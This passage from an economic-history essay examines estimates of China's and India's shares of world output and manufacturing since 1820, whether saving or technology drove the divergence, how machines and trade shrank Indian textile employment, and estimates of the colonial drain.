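| Highest population and income | 383 | 800 | 39.7 | 42 |

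China's estimated share of world output depends a good deal on the income estimates and hardly at all on the population estimates. The share given as "a third" could be anywhere from just over a quarter to two fifths. The top of that range is probably too high, because whatever raises the income estimate for China is likely to raise the estimates for other poor countries too. Setting India's income per person at $800 as well brings China's share back down to about 37 percent.

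Newer data make little difference. In the figures that Bolt and van Zanden published for the OECD, Chinese income per person in 1820 was 1,070 dollars in 2011 prices, and the world average was 1,174. Combined with Maddison's population shares, these figures give China 33 percent of world output in 1820, 18 percent in 1870 and 5 percent in 1950, so its share halved every 48 years on average over the whole period. India's share in 1820 becomes 14 percent instead of 16, and the two countries together have 47 percent. These figures predate the 2023 edition, but that edition uses the same studies for China and India in this period.

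Paul Bairoch, an economic historian who also estimated national product, started from very different relative incomes than Maddison. Alam (2006), in *Global Disparities Since 1800*, traces the disagreement largely to prices. Bairoch nearly doubled the incomes of poor countries to allow for their lower prices, which gave 1750 incomes per person, in 1960 dollars, of $188 for the countries that are now poor and $182 for those that are now rich. Maddison used a smaller correction, partly because he assumed that teachers, doctors and officials in poor countries were only a third as productive as those in rich ones. He acknowledged that another standard set of corrections would have brought his estimates close to Bairoch's.

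Bairoch's totals imply that Africa, Latin America and Asia excluding Japan produced about 71 percent of world output in 1820, while Maddison's imply 63 percent. If China accounted for the same proportion of Bairoch's 71 percent as it did of Maddison's 63 percent, it produced 37 percent of world output. By 1950, both sets of figures put the three regions' share at about 27 percent. Bairoch's figures show these regions growing 1.4 percentage points a year more slowly than the rich regions from 1800 to 1950, and Maddison's show them growing 1.2 points more slowly from 1820 to 1950.

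Every version of the estimates has China losing most of its share, with the share halving roughly every 40 to 55 years. An error in the starting level affects this speed less than it affects the share itself, because the error is spread over 130 years. If Chinese output in 1820 was really 20 percent higher, its average annual growth rate to 1950 falls by only 0.14 percentage points. An error in the benchmark year's prices affects the speed even less, because it multiplies China's output by the same factor in every year and so leaves the growth gap with the rest of the world unchanged.

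Growth estimates for shorter periods are less reliable. In Maddison's figures, China's output grew more slowly than the rest of the world's by about 1.7 percentage points a year both before and after 1870. Those figures assume that Chinese income per person was $600 in 1820. If it was $472 and Maddison's 1870 figure is right, the gap between 1820 and 1870 was under 1.3 points a year. China's relative decline may therefore look steady partly because of the $600 assumption.

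The estimates for 1700 change the most. Maddison estimated that China's share of world output rose from 22 percent in 1700 to 33 percent in 1820. Using Broadberry and colleagues' estimate of Chinese income raises the 1700 share to about 35 percent, while using Xu and colleagues' estimates of income and population raises it to about 31 percent. Elio Lo Cascio and Paolo Malanima have also raised the estimate of European output in 1700 by about $50 billion, which lowers those two figures to 31 and 28 percent and India's share from 24 percent to about 20. With these revisions, China's share rose by only a few points between 1700 and 1820, or not at all, and 1820 no longer looks like an exceptional peak from which to measure China's decline.

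## Whether saving or technology opened the gap

Output per person in China and India fell far behind the world average after 1820 on all of these estimates. The countries that pulled ahead may have saved more, and so given each worker more machines, buildings and railways, or they may have found better techniques and used them well. A country that fears falling behind can protect itself by saving more if saving opened the gap, but if better techniques did, more saving would only add more of the old equipment, and the country would need access to new methods and the competence to run them.

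### How growth accounting divides the credit

Economists usually try to separate the two by growth accounting. They assume that a country's output Y depends on its capital K, its labour L and a measure of efficiency A, so that Y = A·F(K, L). For small changes,

growth of Y = α × growth of K + β × growth of L + growth of A

where α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital and β the share that goes to workers. (In competitive markets each input earns what an extra unit of it adds to output, which is why income shares can serve as weights.) Nobody observes A directly. Its growth, known as total factor productivity growth or TFP growth, is whatever remains after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour. It takes in inventions, but also better organization, workers moving out of farming, and any errors in the other figures.

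Suppose capital earns a third of income in Upland, and output per worker and capital per worker both grow by 2 percent a year. Capital then contributes a third of 2 percent, or 0.67 points, and TFP the other 1.33. Without any new techniques, Upland might have grown by 0.67 percent a year for a while, but growth would have slowed because each addition to capital per worker is worth less than the last. Broadberry and Zhai quote Perkins on Chinese farm tools, "A man can only use one hoe at a time." Eventually people would invest only enough to replace what wore out, and growth would stop.

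Better techniques keep the return on investment from falling, so they also cause much of the investment. If capital grows in step with output, output per worker grows at the TFP growth rate divided by 1 − α, which in Upland is 1.33/0.67, or 2 percent. The same figures therefore support giving technology two thirds of the credit, or all of it if the investment it causes is included.

In Britain, heavy investment followed the inventions. Between the 1690s and the 1830s, GDP per person grew by 0.34 percent a year, and Broadberry and Zhai attribute 0.31 percentage points of that to total factor productivity. From the 1830s to the 1860s it grew by 1.11 percent a year, and two thirds of this came from inputs, mostly equipment and schooling. Between the two periods, growth in capital per person rose from 0.2 to 1.7 percent a year. One would expect this order if steam engines and spinning machines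 had made investment worthwhile, though the timing alone can't prove it.

### Machines that paid where wages were high

The economic historian Robert Allen doubts that the contributions of saving and technology can be separated. His *Technology and the Great Divergence* (2011) estimated output and capital per worker for 17 countries, going back to 1820 where records allow. In 1985 dollars, a British worker in 1820 produced $4,408 with $1,841 of capital, and an American worker in 1990 produced $36,701 with $34,705.

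The division of credit between capital and technology depends on which one the British of 1820 are assumed to have acquired first. If they had first acquired the American amount of capital, they would have gained nothing from it with the techniques of 1820, so technology gets credit for the entire rise. If they had first acquired the techniques of 1990, output would have reached $7,672 a worker with their existing $1,841 of capital per worker. That increase is a tenth of the rise, which leaves 90 percent of the credit for capital.

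The order matters this much because, in Allen's view, most progress since the industrial revolution improved production only at the high levels of capital per worker that rich countries were using. This happened because replacing workers with machines saves more money where wages are high. If a machine costs $100 a year in interest, fuel and repairs and replaces two spinners, an employer who pays each spinner $60 a year saves $20 by buying it, while one who pays $30 loses $40. High British wages therefore made it profitable to invent and install such machines there. Cheap coal, which Allen stresses in other work, made them cheaper to run. The machines raised output per worker and eventually wages, and higher wages made it worth inventing machines that used still more capital. Employers in low-wage countries had no reason to adopt a machine until improvements made it profitable even with cheap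 labour.

Allen's data fit this account. He finds no clear improvement in productivity between 1820 and 1990 where workers had less than $5,000 of capital each. India in 1990 had $1,946 of capital per worker, slightly more than Britain in 1820, but produced less, at $3,235 per worker. At the highest levels of capital per worker, productivity grew by 1.7 percent a year.

The 57 countries for which he has 1965 and 1990 figures lie close to a single curve, on which 1 percent more capital per worker goes with 0.586 percent more output per worker. If capital's contribution matched its share of income, about a third, the increase would be little more than half as large. The curve is the best argument for accumulation, since it suggests that a country that saves enough can adopt techniques that richer countries have already developed. But it doesn't establish whether capital made these economies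 productive or productive economies attracted capital.

### The same machines in different hands

Clark and Feenstra (2003), in *Technology in the Great Divergence*, argue that capital went where it was productive. If investors can lend anywhere, they add capital to an efficient country until the return there falls to the level elsewhere. If capital earns a third of income, a country twice as efficient as another ends up with 2.8 times the capital and output per worker.

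Interest rates before the First World War give some support to the view that capital moved easily between countries. Between 1870 and 1913, railway bonds returned 3.65 percent a year in India, 3.74 percent in Britain and 6.03 percent in the United States. The Indian government guaranteed its railways' bonds, so a mill owner in Bombay probably paid more to borrow. But government bond yields in 19 countries also had no significant relation to income. Poor countries had as much railway per unit of GDP as rich ones, leaving aside thinly settled countries such as Canada and Argentina. If capital was this mobile, Britain was 4.4 times as efficient as India in 1910, which is enough to produce the eightfold difference in income.

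By then poor countries could buy the same machines as rich ones. In 1906, sending a ton of cotton goods 30 miles by rail from Manchester to Liverpool cost 8 shillings, and shipping it 7,250 miles from Liverpool to Bombay cost only 30 shillings. Lancashire's machine makers sold complete mills and supplied the managers and skilled workers to start them up. India had more miles of railway than Britain, with Europeans and Anglo-Indians in nearly all the skilled and supervisory posts. Yet Clark and Feenstra put the efficiency of Indian railways at 39 percent of the British level, and their figures for China come to about half the British level. Some of this gap probably reflects thin traffic rather than poor operation, since Sweden's railways scored lower than China's.

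Cotton mills make a cleaner comparison. Clark (1987), in *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?*, used reports by American trade officials to compare mills around 1910. Input prices alone should have been driving British mills out of business. A worker's 55-hour week cost $5 in Britain, 78 cents in India and 54 cents in China, and labour made up over 60 percent of the British cost of turning cotton into cloth. Machinery cost more in Asia, but a Chinese mill staffed like a British one would still have made cloth at about half the British cost. It would have earned 22 percent a year on its capital, compared with the 8 percent Clark assumes for Britain.

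Asian mills had far more workers for the same machinery. Counting in looms, or the equivalent number of spindles, each worker minded 2.97 machines in New England, 2.04 in Britain, 0.53 in Japan, 0.50 in India and 0.48 in China. Clark goes through the possible explanations and rejects them in turn:

- Cheap labour could justify extra hands if they got more out of each machine. But Indian and Chinese spindles produced less yarn per hour than English ones in 1910. Even a gain of 15 percent, roughly what Chinese mills achieved in the 1920s, would justify only about a seventh of China's extra workers.
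- Poor cotton breaks more often and needs more mending. Yet mills were just as overstaffed in tasks that breakages didn't affect, such as removing full spools.
- The machines were mostly British, and so were 27 of Bombay's 55 mill managers in 1895.
- Workers in new industries lack experience. But the industry in the American South grew almost as fast as China's, with farm families who had never seen a factory, and each worker there minded more than five times as many machines.

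Clark concludes that local culture seems to have determined how much workers did. His comparison is strong, but this conclusion is weak because "culture" here means whatever the other explanations leave unexplained. Clark and Feenstra report later figures that also count against it. Between 1905–09 and 1935–39, output per worker rose by 6 percent in Bombay's mills and by 181 percent in Japan's, although both bought their machinery in England. Japanese workers had started out tending hardly more machines than Indian workers. A fixed national culture can't explain why output per worker nearly tripled in 30 years. Management, training or the organization of work seem more likely explanations, and none of these is a matter of saving.

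The mills also pose a problem for Allen's argument. By 1910, spinning machinery run at British staffing levels would have been far more profitable in China than in Britain, so low wages were no obstacle to using it. His argument works better for the first decades of machine spinning, when the equipment was crude, and he accepts that some techniques eventually improve enough to become profitable in poor countries.

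### Late arrival and thin use

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) studied 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. A technology's use relative to GDP, measured for example by the number of telephone lines, follows a curve of much the same shape in every country. The curve can start later in some countries (an adoption lag) or run lower (a lower intensity of use).

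The average lag was 42 years, and the average intensity outside the West, which here includes Japan, was 47 percent of the Western level. Over the two centuries the lags shrank, most of all in poor countries. But poor countries used newer inventions less intensively, relative to rich countries, than they had used older ones.

Comin and Mestieri then put these trends into a growth model, in which the ratio of Western to non-Western income grew 2.9-fold between 1820 and 2000. The actual ratio grew 3.9-fold, from 1.9 to 7.2. The late arrival of technologies outside the West accounts for a significant part of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and their less intensive use there accounts for the divergence in the twentieth.

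This supports the case for technology, though less strongly than it first appears. A country can have few telephone lines because it runs them badly or because nobody will lend the money to build them. Comin and Mestieri list access to credit among the things that could lower intensity, and they don't try to explain why intensity diverged. Some of what they count as a technology gap may therefore be a shortage of capital.

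### China and India compared

Broadberry and Fukao write in *The Cambridge Economic History of the Modern World* that investment and technology are only proximate causes of the gap. They find it more puzzling that the lagging economies did not follow the leaders. China and India seem to have had different reasons for not following.

Machines came late to China. It had very few cotton mills before 1895, when it had to let foreigners build them. Its cotton industry then grew by 10 percent a year, though from almost nothing. In nine sampled years between 1890 and 1914, the Lancashire firm Platt took 66 orders for spinning frames from India, 66 from Japan and five from China. China also built few railways before 1914.

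Whether China also saved too little is unknown. In Broadberry and Zhai's growth accounts, Chinese output per person fell by 0.30 percent a year between the 1690s and the 1840s. TFP accounts for 0.10 percentage points of the fall, and shrinking inputs per person, above all land, account for the rest. But because records are lacking, Broadberry and Zhai assume that China's capital grew exactly as fast as its output, so the accounts cannot be used to detect a shortage of saving. Under their high and low alternatives for capital growth, TFP still fell by between 0.05 and 0.16 percent a year, so the decline in efficiency does not depend on the assumption. However, the accounts end in the 1840s, before most of China's loss of share.

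India got the machines much earlier. Calcutta got a steam-powered cotton mill in 1817, 46 years after the first modern spinning factory in Britain, and by 1910 the country had nearly 33,000 miles of railway. Yet output per person grew by only about a quarter of a percent a year between 1820 and 1913. So buying the leader's equipment, with help from its engineers and cheap foreign loans, was not enough for fast growth.

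India as a whole was short of capital. Allen estimates that it had about $500 per worker in the mid-nineteenth century, when north-western Europe and the United States had several thousand. But Indians had little reason to build more mills. Gross profits in Bombay's mills were 5 to 8 percent of fixed capital between 1905 and 1924, and about zero in the following decade, as Japanese competition grew. More saving would have paid for more mills with similarly low returns. If Bombay's output per worker had risen as Japan's did, the same saving would have earned far more, and Indians would probably have saved more.

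### How far thrift could have gone

If China had tried to keep up by investing more, it would have needed to invest about 9 percent of its output just to keep output per person level. This estimate uses Broadberry and Zhai's figures for initial capital (two years' output) and depreciation (4 percent a year), and assumes that the population grew by 0.3 percent a year.

If capital has a weight of one third, an extra point of growth requires capital per person to grow by 3 percent a year. That takes investment of 2 × (3 + 0.3 + 4), or about 15 percent of output. Because capital then grows faster than output, each further year of the same growth requires investing a larger share of output than the last. The first two rows of the table assume that techniques never change. The other two use the slope of Allen's curve, on which more capital also brings better techniques.

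| Investment needed, percent of output | At the start | After 35 years | After 70 years | After 130 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point of growth, fixed techniques | 15 | 29 | 59 | over 100 |
| 2 points of growth, fixed techniques | 21 | 84 | over 100 | over 100 |
| 1 point of growth, Allen's curve | 12 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 points of growth, Allen's curve | 15 | 25 | 41 | 97 |

With fixed techniques, higher saving could have offset a growth gap of one percentage point for about a generation and a gap of two points for perhaps 15 years. On Allen's curve, it could have offset a one-point gap for the whole 130 years. China's output per person grew 1.1 points more slowly than the world's, so in theory saving might just have been enough, if a country where most people lived near subsistence could have invested up to 30 percent of its output.

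Even that is doubtful, for two reasons. In 1820 rich countries were still inventing the techniques on the upper part of Allen's curve, so China would have had to import each one as it appeared and learn to run it. And if Clark and Feenstra are right that capital follows efficiency, the curve exaggerates what capital does by itself, and the true requirement is closer to the first two rows. High investment did accompany Asia's catch-up growth after 1950, but by then it could bring in a large stock of existing foreign techniques.

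Saving can still protect savers' own wealth, even where it can't stop their country's share of world output from falling. Savers in a lagging country can lend to the leading country, or buy shares in its companies, and earn the return on capital there. Their own country's GDP would keep shrinking relative to the world's, but their wealth could grow as fast as that of the leading country's capital owners if they saved as large a share of their returns and foreign courts kept honouring their claims.

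## How India lost its place in world manufacturing

India's share of world manufacturing fell much faster than its share of world GDP. Around 1750 it made about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods, by hand, and cotton cloth was its main export. By 1900 it made about 2 percent. Its share of world GDP was still 7.5 percent in 1913.

### How much India declined and how much others grew

The manufacturing figures come from Paul Bairoch, who published them in 1982. He estimated manufacturing output per person, including handicrafts as well as factory goods, on a scale that sets Britain in 1900 at 100. Multiplying output per person by population gives each country's total, and dividing that by the world total gives its share. *Mughal Decline, Climate Change, and Britain's Industrial Ascent* (Clingingsmith and Williamson, 2005) points out that he had only scattered evidence on employment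 and output for India. That paper reproduces his shares, and the textbook *A History of Western Society* reproduces his figures per person.

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1830 | 1880 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, percent of world manufacturing | 24.5 | 19.7 | 17.6 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| China, percent | 32.8 | 33.3 | 29.8 | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| Developed countries, percent | 27.0 | 32.3 | 39.5 | 79.1 | 92.5 |
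| India, output per person | 7 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Britain, output per person | 10 | 16 | 25 | 87 | 115 |

Most of the fall came between 1830 and 1880, when India's share halved every 19 years. For that to happen, Indian manufacturing had to grow 3.7 percentage points a year slower than the world's, a far wider gap than any in total output in the nineteenth century. *Consumption of Cotton Cloth in India, 1795-1940* (Roy 2011) gives population figures that imply about 208 million Indians in 1830 and 254 million in 1880. Multiplying these by Bairoch's per-person figures shows that Indian manufacturing output fell by about 60 percent, or 1.8 percent a year, while the world's grew by 1.9 percent a year. About half of the lost share came from Indian decline and half from growth elsewhere. Bairoch's per-person figure of 2 for 1880 is rounded and could be anything from 1.5 to 2.5, so Indian decline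 may account for anywhere from a third to two thirds of the loss. If Indian output had stayed at its 1830 level, India's share would still have dropped to about 7 percent.

India's smaller loss between 1750 and 1800 came instead from other countries making more while its own total output hardly changed. Indian output per person fell from 7 to 6 on Bairoch's scale, but the population grew by perhaps 14 percent. Chinese output per person fell even further, from 8 to 6, but China kept its share because its population was booming. Clingingsmith and Williamson nonetheless take the fact that China's share held up as evidence that something was wrong in India in particular.

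### Dear grain, then cheap cloth

Nobody counted India's spinners and weavers in the eighteenth century, so Clingingsmith and Williamson infer what happened to them from prices. Their model has three products: grain, cloth, and export crops such as opium, indigo and raw cotton. Grain stays within India, so Indian harvests determine its price. Cloth and export crops sell at world prices, which India cannot influence. Labour is the only input, and workers can move between the three products. Because most workers live close to subsistence, their wage must always buy the same amount of grain, so money wages rise with the price of grain.

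Employment in textiles then depends on the "own wage", which is the money wage divided by the price of cloth:

growth of textile employment = −(growth of money wages − growth of cloth price) / (1 − γ)

where γ, a number below 1, measures how much output responds to extra workers. If γ is 0.5, a 1 percent rise in the own wage cuts textile employment by 2 percent.

Suppose a weaver in Lowland makes ten shillings' worth of cloth a day and a day's food costs eight shillings. If a drought raises the cost of food to twelve shillings, the weaver can no longer afford it. If new machines in Upland instead cut the price of cloth by 30 percent, the weaver earns seven shillings, which is also less than the cost of food. The own wage reflects both shocks, so a historian with prices and wages can estimate the pressure on weavers without knowing how many there were.

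Clingingsmith and Williamson think that dear grain did most of the damage before 1810 and cheap British cloth did most of it afterwards. A later version with revised figures, Williamson (2008), in *Globalization and the Great Divergence*, distinguishes four periods:

- From 1700 to 1760 Indian cloth still dominated world markets. The Mughal empire, which had ruled most of India, was breaking up and grain prices nearly doubled, but the own wage fell until 1730 and then stayed flat.
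- From 1760 to 1810 India lost much of its export market. The states that succeeded the empire fought each other, drew men and bullocks away from farming, and took half or more of the crop, where the Mughals had taken at most 40 percent. Droughts came in 40 percent of years between 1785 and 1825, compared with 18 percent between 1650 and 1774. Grain prices soared and the own wage roughly tripled.
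- From 1810 to 1860 India lost much of its home market. Grain stopped getting dearer, but factories and cheaper shipping pushed down the price of cloth, and the own wage roughly tripled again.
- From 1860 to 1913 the decline slowed and then reversed as Indian mills grew.

The own wage rose far less in England than in India. Relative to the English own wage, the Indian one was 2.3 times as high in 1810 as it had been in 1760, and by 1845 it was 6.2 times as high. In proportional terms, almost half of that increase therefore came before 1810, when India did not yet import factory cloth in large quantities.

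The case for the third period is much stronger than the case for expensive grain before 1810. The 2005 paper has Indian wage data for only 13 years between 1595 and 1870, with none between 1750 and 1807, and fills the gaps by drawing straight lines between the known values. Its figures also conflict with the assumption that wages kept up with grain prices. Between the late 1760s and 1810, grain became more than five times as expensive relative to cloth, while wages somewhat more than doubled relative to cloth. A day's wage therefore bought about half as much grain in 1810 as in the late 1760s.

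According to Williamson, cloth prices also halved between 1785 and 1810, when British spinners already had machines. If cloth cost about as much in 1765 as in 1785, that halving explains more of the tripled own wage than the rise in money wages does. Broadberry and Bishnupriya Gupta compared production costs directly. They found that British wages were more than four times as high as Indian ones in the early eighteenth century, which encouraged the British to develop machinery. The cost advantage had begun to move to Britain by the late eighteenth century, but expensive raw cotton kept the shift from being completed until after the Napoleonic Wars.

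Williamson's other argument for domestic causes is that India's export prices rose only 15 percent relative to its import prices between 1800 and 1870. That ratio more than doubled in the Middle East, Southeast Asia and Latin America, as one would expect where foreign factories were making imports cheap. But cotton cloth still made up a third of India's exports in 1811, so cheaper cloth lowered India's export prices as well as its import prices. The ratio could therefore change little even as weavers lost their livelihoods.

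Exports were also a small part of the industry. Williamson estimates that India sold only 6 or 7 percent of its cloth abroad in 1800, and uses this to explain why growing exports in the late eighteenth century do not disprove an overall decline. By the same reasoning, losing foreign markets can't have shrunk the industry much. Roy puts exports even lower, at 1 or 2 percent of production in 1795. Roy has not seen enough evidence to accept or reject the drought thesis.

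### The handlooms that survived

Roy used the size of India's cotton crop to estimate how much cloth Indians made. In 1860 they planted about 5 million acres, each yielding 90 pounds of cleaned cotton, and exported 204 million pounds. After exports, other uses such as quilts, and waste in spinning, 168 million pounds of yarn remained. Adding 31 million pounds of imported yarn, and assuming 5.2 square yards to the pound, gives 1,035 million square yards of cloth.

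Nagar (2024), in *Essays in the Economic History of India*, an Oxford thesis, takes a later version of Roy's output series and divides it by estimates of output per worker to get employment. (Cloth is in millions of square yards and workers are in millions.)

| | 1820 | 1840 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1920 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handloom cloth | 1,066 | 1,027 | 1,035 | 677 | 1,144 | 1,284 | 1,945 |
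| Indian mill cloth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 124 | 551 | 1,700 | 3,949 |
| Net imports of cloth | −25 | 198 | 825 | 1,332 | 2,118 | 1,366 | 535 |
| Hand weavers | 2.65 | 2.55 | 2.57 | 1.68 | 2.84 | 2.43 | 2.10 |
| Hand spinners | 4.35 | 3.84 | 4.54 | 2.89 | about 0.8 | about 0.8 | 0.81 |

On these figures, handloom output barely changed before 1860, fell by a third over the next 20 years and then recovered. The date of the recovery is uncertain because Roy's 2011 paper gives only 646 million square yards for 1900, but both series reach 1,945 million by 1940. Between 1820 and 1880, annual net imports rose by about 1,360 million square yards but Indian production fell by only about 265 million, so four fifths of the increase in imports went into higher consumption.

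Handlooms lasted because they could make kinds of cloth that power looms made badly. A power loom was fast at plain cloth, such as the white dhotis that men wore, but coloured and patterned cloth required frequent changes of yarn, which slowed it considerably. Saris were usually decorated, so handloom weavers kept much of that market. They also bought cheap machine-made yarn. After 1900 many adopted the flying shuttle, a device nearly two centuries old that let each weaver make more cloth. By the early 1940s, 81 percent of handlooms in Madras and 67 percent in Bengal had one, but only 5 percent in Punjab.

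However, the apparent stability before 1860 is partly an assumption, because Roy had no national figures for cotton acreage in 1820 or 1840. He inferred the 1840 figure from districts in western India where planting had changed little by 1860, and got the 1820 figure by adding the land needed to replace imported yarn. A collapse in spinning before 1840 would show up in his estimates only if it had also reduced cotton planting in those districts.

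Even so, Roy's series suggests that Bairoch overstated the decline in Indian manufacturing. Indian cloth production fell by about a quarter between 1830 and 1880, while Bairoch's figures imply that all manufacturing fell by about 60 percent. If the rest of manufacturing did no worse than cloth, India still made about 5 percent of the world's manufactured goods in 1880, and growth elsewhere accounts for nearly four fifths of the share it had lost since 1830.

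### Bihar, Bengal and the census

The best local evidence comes from Bihar in eastern India, where the East India Company's surveyor Francis Buchanan Hamilton recorded occupations between 1809 and 1813. The historian Amiya Bagchi compared this survey with the 1901 census. Clingingsmith and Williamson report that the share of people who depended on industry fell from at least 21.6 percent to 8.5 percent. Cotton accounted for 11.3 points of the 13.1-point drop, while other crafts fell only from 9.0 to 7.2 percent. At least in Bihar, this makes it hard to defend Bairoch's figure by assuming that other crafts collapsed.

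Most of those who lost work were women who spun at home in the afternoons. They earned about 3.25 rupees a year, while a male labourer who worked 200 days earned about 8. For some, spinning only supplemented the household's income, so counts of lost jobs overstate the loss of full-time work.

The survey and the census are 90 years apart, so they don't show when the decline between them happened. Censuses show little further movement out of industry after 1881. Clingingsmith and Williamson conclude from this that most of the nineteenth-century loss came before 1850, but the evidence fits a collapse in the 1860s and 1870s equally well. Roy and Nagar place the collapse in those decades, as railways carried mill yarn and cloth inland. They cite the historian Om Prakash, who estimates that 3.6 million textile jobs were lost between 1850 and 1880. Roy cites work by Ray suggesting that fewer jobs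 disappeared in Bengal than earlier calculations had implied.

### Machines or imports

Most of the market that hand spinners lost between 1860 and 1880 went to Indian mills. Hand-spun yarn fell from 168 million pounds a year to 107 million, while Indian mills' yarn output rose from almost nothing to 81 million. Yarn imports barely changed, at just over 30 million pounds. Weavers, by contrast, faced mainly British competition, since cloth imports grew about four times as much as Indian mills' cloth output.

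To separate the effects of trade and technology, Nagar modeled the whole economy and compared the India that traded with two hypothetical Indias that did not. One could use modern textile machinery, and the other had to keep early nineteenth-century methods. If employment falls about as much in the closed India with machines as it did in the real one, imports were not essential to the job losses. In the simulations, technology is the main cause of those losses. Later evidence supports this finding, because the number of hand weavers fell by about 740,000 between 1900 and 1940, while tariffs were rising and handloom output was growing. India made nearly six times as much cloth in 1940 as in 1860, with about half as many cotton workers. Nagar (2026), in *Indian deindustrialization revisited*, extends the employment estimates back to 1800.

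Machines can explain most of India's lost manufacturing employment even if trade explains much of its lost share of world manufacturing, because that share depends on where the goods were made. In 1880 India imported about 62 percent of the cloth it used. If Indian mills had made all of it, few of the hand spinners would have kept their work, but Indian cloth production would have been up to 2.7 times as large. The actual increase would have been smaller, since Indians would have bought less cloth if it had cost more.

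### What tariffs could have changed

Britain protected its cotton industry while that industry was weak. Between 1701 and 1722 Parliament shut Indian cottons out of the English market, though merchants could still ship them to Africa and the Americas. In the nineteenth century Britain imposed free trade on India, while the United States, Latin America, Canada and Australia set high tariffs on manufactured imports. Jawaharlal Nehru, later India's first prime minister, blamed the free trade policy for ruining Indian industry.

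Other countries' experience gives some support to that view. Williamson estimates that foreign producers raised their share of Mexico's textile market from 25 to 40 percent over most of the nineteenth century. India was a net exporter of textiles in 1800, but by 1877 foreign producers had about 60 percent of its market. The Ottoman Empire, which Britain did not rule, lost about as much of its market as India, but commercial treaties limited its tariffs too.

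After India gained tariff protection in the 1920s, its net cloth imports fell from 1,366 million square yards in 1920 to 535 million in 1940, and mill output more than doubled. The tariffs probably weren't the only reason for the industry's growth, because mill output had already tripled between 1900 and 1920, when India still had free trade. Tariffs sixty years earlier might also have reduced imports and increased mill output, but they would have made cloth more expensive and protected mill owners better than handicraft workers.

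India even beat Britain decisively in jute, a coarse fibre used for sacks, without tariff protection. *Why was India able to beat Britain at jute but not cotton* (Nagar, 2025) compares costs in the two industries from 1860 to 1940. The overstaffing that Clark described used up most of India's wage advantage in cotton, but a smaller share in jute. Nagar rejects bad management as the reason for the overstaffing, because owners could have made large extra profits for decades by cutting it. Clark's puzzle about Indian mill labour therefore remains unsolved, and a tariff would have made competing imports more expensive without fixing the overstaffing.

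### When a rival's growth lowers output

A rival's growth can reduce a country's output through trade, as well as its share. As Lancashire's mills became more productive, they lowered the price of cloth everywhere their goods could reach. Indian spinners and weavers were as productive as before, but a day's earnings bought less food, and some of them stopped working in textiles. The growth gap in textiles therefore widened because Indian output fell as well as because British output rose.

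This requires the two countries to sell close substitutes in the same market, and the slower one to have neither the new methods nor a barrier to imports. Distance protected inland India from imports until the railways came. Sari weavers kept their customers even after that, because the mills offered no good substitute.

An economy can grow while its industry shrinks. If imports get cheaper or export crops fetch higher prices, workers who leave weaving can move to better-paid work, and Clingingsmith and Williamson accept that GDP then rises in the short run. If industry shrinks because the country's own productivity has fallen, GDP falls too. India's total output rose slowly between 1820 and 1870, which suits the first case better. Gupta, author of *An Economic History of India* (2025), called for a long view of colonial rule at the book's launch, according to the University of Warwick's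 *New book on India exposes old myths and establishes new facts* (2025). Over the long run, the link between industry and income is less simple, since Indian income per person fell while textile exports flourished, and income levelled off in the century when India became an exporter of crops.

The greater harm to India may have come later, through slower growth. If factories build up skills and investment that farms do not, a country that moves from industry into farming because crop prices are high can grow more slowly for generations. Clingingsmith and Williamson raise this possibility, but their model leaves out capital and learning, so they can't use it to estimate the loss.

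## How much colonial transfers added to the loss

India paid for British rule out of its own taxes, and part of the money went to Britain every year. Indian nationalists called this the drain, meaning transfers for which India received no equivalent return. India could not invest this money at home, so the drain may help explain why its economy grew more slowly than the world's. How much it explains depends on the size of the transfers and what would otherwise have happened to the money.

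### From land tax to London

Until 1757 British merchants paid for Indian goods largely in silver and gold. The East India Company, a British trading company with its own army, then defeated the ruler of Bengal, and by 1765 it controlled the province's taxes. Nogues-Marco (2021), in *Measuring Colonial Extraction*, used the Company's budgets to trace how it turned those taxes into exports. The Company almost stopped sending silver and gold to India and bought goods there with land tax revenue.

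Suppose a village pays 100 rupees in tax, and the Company's agent spends them on cloth from the village's weavers. The village has its 100 rupees back but has lost the cloth, which the Company sells in London. Private importers could also pay the Company in London, and its office in India would then pay the exporter out of tax revenue.

When tax surpluses fell short, the Company borrowed, mostly from its own British officials. In 1833 Parliament ended the Company's trade and turned its debts, including those from buying goods, into India's public debt. Indian taxpayers also paid the shareholders' dividends.

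The British Crown took over India's government in 1858, and the main official payments became known as the "home charges". They covered interest on India's debt, pensions, military and railway supplies, and the administration's offices in London. British officials and firms also sent home savings and profits. To earn the pounds for these transfers, India had to export more than it imported, so most estimates of the drain start from its export surplus.

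### Estimates from £200 million to $45 trillion

Dadabhai Naoroji, an Indian cotton trader and politician, made the first systematic estimates of colonial transfers from India. He took the excess of India's exports over its imports and added the profit on the exports. *Deindustrialisation and the Drain Theory* (Gadre, 2021) gives Naoroji's total for 1835 to 1872 as at least £200 million, or a little over £5 million a year, excluding interest.

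Interest can make such totals much larger. Naoroji quoted an earlier British writer, Montgomery Martin, who compounded a drain of £3 million a year over 30 years at 12 percent, the usual Indian rate. The payments alone add up to £90 million, but Martin's total was £724 million. At 5 percent it would have been about £200 million.

The economist Utsa Patnaik calculated the best-known modern total, $44.6 trillion. According to Al Jazeera's *How Britain stole $45 trillion from India*, she divided the years from 1765 to 1938 into four periods, estimated the transfers in each, and compounded them at about 5 percent from the middle of each period to the present. Al Jazeera calls 5 percent modest because it is below the market rate, but *Unequal Exchange and North-South Relations* (Nievas and Piketty, 2025) puts the average return on foreign assets between 1800 and 1914 at 3 to 4 percent. A pound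 taken in 1850 grows to about £4,000 after 170 years at 5 percent, but only to about £150 at 3 percent. A compounded total is a fair estimate of what Britain would owe if the transfers had been a loan that it never serviced. It is a poor guide to how much faster India would have grown, because nobody reinvests all their returns for two centuries.

The drain as a share of national income is more useful for questions about growth. In *The World Economy*, Maddison (2001) measured it by India's export surplus, which was 1.0 percent of India's net domestic product in 1868–72, 1.3 percent in 1911–15 and 0.9 percent in 1926–30. He estimated that this was about a fifth of India's net savings.

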